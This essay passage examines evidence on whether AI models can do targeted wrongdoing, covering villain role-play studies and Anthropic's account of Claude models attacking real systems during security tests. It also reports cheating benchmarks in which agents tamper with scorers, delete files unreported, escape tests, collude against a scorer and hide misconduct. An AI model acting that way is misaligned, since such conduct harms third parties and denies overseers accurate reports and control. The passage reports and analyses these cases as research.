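In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models act out scenes from fiction. They chose 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *A Game of Thrones*. Each model read a profile of its character and a description of the scene, and had to respond as an expert actor would.

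Another language model then judged the performance. It listed every lapse from the character's personality and rated how serious each was, from 1 to 5. The score was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the total of those ratings, M is the rating of the worst lapse and T is the number of times the character speaks. If a character speaks six times and has two lapses, rated 2 and 3, the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1. The last term makes up for the fact that longer parts give a model more chances to slip.

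Paragons averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop is between flawed but good characters and selfish ones, and moving from selfishness to malice lowers the average by only another 0.09.

In one scene, a cunning queen called Maeve wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6, the model that played villains best, had her smile, drop hints and probe for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool" and give away valuable information for almost nothing, while he shoved her and threatened to send her back in pieces. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced subtle manipulation with open aggression like this. Someone who schemed that way in Helen's accounts department would soon have been found out.

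Yi and colleagues don't report checking the judge's scores against those of human readers, and a model that can't write subtle malice might also fail to recognise it. A high score also doesn't always mean skill at wrongdoing, since a perfect portrayal of Joffrey, who is impulsive and childish, would show him as incompetent.

### Unable or held back?

If the models can't portray a skilled manipulator, that counts against the ability claim, and perhaps against the knowledge claim too. If their training only stops them from showing what they can do, the result is about their disposition. Yi and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that safety training discourages deceit more than it discourages anger, so a model asked to play a schemer plays a bully instead.

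Their own evidence for this is weak. They point out that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 at playing villains. But Grok 4 Fast's score fell as much from paragons to villains as Claude Opus 4.1's (0.75), and Qwen3-Max ranked last. They also stress that models lost an average of 3.54 points on deceitful villains. Yet models lost more on loyal villains (3.74), and presumably no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty.

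Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, provide better evidence. They tested five openly available models on 211 characters, and all five played immoral characters worse than moral ones. Human raters saw the same trend. The researchers then compared a model before and after preference training. Its scores for staying true to the character were:

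| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moral characters | 15.88 | 16.67 |
| Immoral characters | 13.44 | 7.01 |

Before this training, the difference in how well the model played moral and immoral characters was small enough to be due to chance. Afterwards, the model was much worse at playing immoral characters and no worse at playing moral ones.

At least some of the skill must have survived the training, because Jun and colleagues also narrowed the gap substantially without retraining. They changed how a model chooses its words so that the parts of a profile about the character's values count for more. Preference training doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Immoral characters already did worse before it, on an average that also covered the quality of the story, perhaps because convincing villains are harder to write.

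Other results suggest that models understand bad characters better than they play them. In *RoleCDE*, Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models a role and a choice between the option that suited the role and the moral option. For example, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor problem that could delay an urgent shipment. Twelve models chose the moral option more than half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with its role 13 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 59 percent.

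Any of these models could have picked either option, so they differ in what they tend to do. In 69 percent of its answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 weighed the role's interests against the moral ones before choosing the moral option. It seems to have understood what the role called for and declined to do it.

Costa and Vicente also had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3, none of them retrained, fill in the moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters, such as a preacher obsessed with purity and with punishing people he sees as impure. The answers consistently gave little weight to care and fairness, even when they gave the highest possible weight to something else, such as loyalty. When Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o play a fraudster, it played the part well enough to help train people against real fraud, though it was given a list of tactics.

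So training probably keeps these models from playing villains nearly as well as they could. The role-playing results are therefore weak evidence against the ability claim. They are not strong evidence for it either, because writing a convincing manipulator is different from manipulating someone. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play villains much better.

Playing villains badly is not a sign of moral competence in a model either. A morally competent agent can tell that it is fine to lie to a spouse to keep a surprise party secret, and should be able to tell that a liar in a story hurts nobody. A model that is reluctant to write lies in both fiction and real life may have learned to avoid deceitful language without understanding what is wrong with deceit.

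### Harm without malice

Released models have also done real harm, though not by acting like villains. In July 2026, Anthropic described three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Each test asked the model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it.

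At first, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now blamed *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

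The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Researchers re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote more often that it might be doing harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

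Mythos 5 was capable of judging that evidence better than it did. When researchers showed the same material to other copies of the model, without the task that had led up to it, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. "False belief" is therefore too generous a description of this case, since a dealer who buys suspiciously cheap watches and avoids asking where they came from may also sincerely say that he never knew they were stolen.

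It doesn't describe Claude Opus 4.7 well either. That model recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most re-runs.

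The models did harm because they gave too much weight to finishing an ordinary assignment and too little to who might get hurt. This doesn't look like reversed values. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything, and some of the models tried to stop the task. Unlike in the retraining experiments, nobody had tried to make the models worse.

These break-ins don't quite count as targeted wrongdoing, because the models weren't trying to wrong anyone. They do show that the models can defeat a particular organisation's defences, which would help someone who did want to wrong it. That supports the ability claim only for this kind of crime. The skill comes from knowing about computers, and a model could have all of it without any moral competence.

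The assessment also mentions a case in which moral knowledge didn't prevent misconduct. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, which it had earlier described as unethical. People also act against their moral views. Many of the ethics professors who disapproved of eating meat ate it anyway.

In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to wronging a particular person. They took unauthorised actions that included trying to trick a human into running malicious code, according to *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's assessment did not cover these tests, so its finding that Claude hid nothing doesn't extend to them. Tricking someone requires some idea of what that person will believe, but an attempt is weaker evidence of ability than a success would be.

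### Do more capable models cheat more?

If competence at wrongdoing made a model more likely to do wrong, the most capable models should behave worst. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the agents work through 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with repeated runs.

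Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The results for some of the 20 models were:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
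| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the best few models could easily change. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 4 and 63 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, and they cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster and cheaper models. So bad conduct doesn't simply rise with ability. But greater ability may not be the reason some models behave better. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic may have improved its training against cheating as well as the model's general ability.

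A more capable model may also have less need to cheat, because it can complete more tasks without cheating. Or it may cheat in ways that testers miss. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating could become a bigger problem for testers if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat.

GPT-6.2 Astra probably knows how to cheat, despite its low rate of doing so. Faisal reports that in July other OpenAI agents escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. OpenAI's best model a few months later is unlikely to have lost that ability, so the difference is probably in what it tends to do.

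The tracker's cheating test is weak evidence about targeted wrongdoing. The agent that deleted the other team's file had not picked that team as a victim or found out what would hurt it. An agent could get a perfect score on the test and still be skilled at defrauding widows, if someone gave it a reason to.

### Inferring ability from conduct

A model's conduct can change a great deal while its abilities stay the same. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, they cheated in 33.0 percent of runs. With the strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure, they did so in 8.5 percent. The warning can't have made the models forget how to cheat. (Four of them cheated more after a warning.)

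A model's conduct can also depend on what it sees other models do. In experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026) let agents see one another's work (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). When the shared record was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Some of these agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, so someone who had observed them only in that setting would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat in a group.

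Models don't reliably report their own wrongdoing. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, and that all five cheated but most wouldn't admit it when asked. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

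Models may also recognise that they are in a test. A model may then behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks the situation isn't real. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent.

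The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. They might behave much better on the real internet if that belief guided them, but they might not if it was an excuse of the kind Mythos 5 made. The simulation can't be used to tell which is true, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions from it. Its tests before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave so badly.

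Conduct is much better evidence of ability when a model succeeds at something than when it doesn't. One fast lap proves that a runner is fast, but a slow lap proves very little, because the runner may be going slowly on purpose, as Socrates pointed out to Hippias. Likewise, an assistant that has never defrauded anyone may have lacked the ability, the will or the opportunity.

Wright and colleagues avoided this difficulty in people by telling them to lie. Researchers can likewise instruct a model to deceive simulated victims as well as it can. Success would tell them something about its ability, but if it blusters like Claude's Maeve, they still have to find out whether it was holding back.
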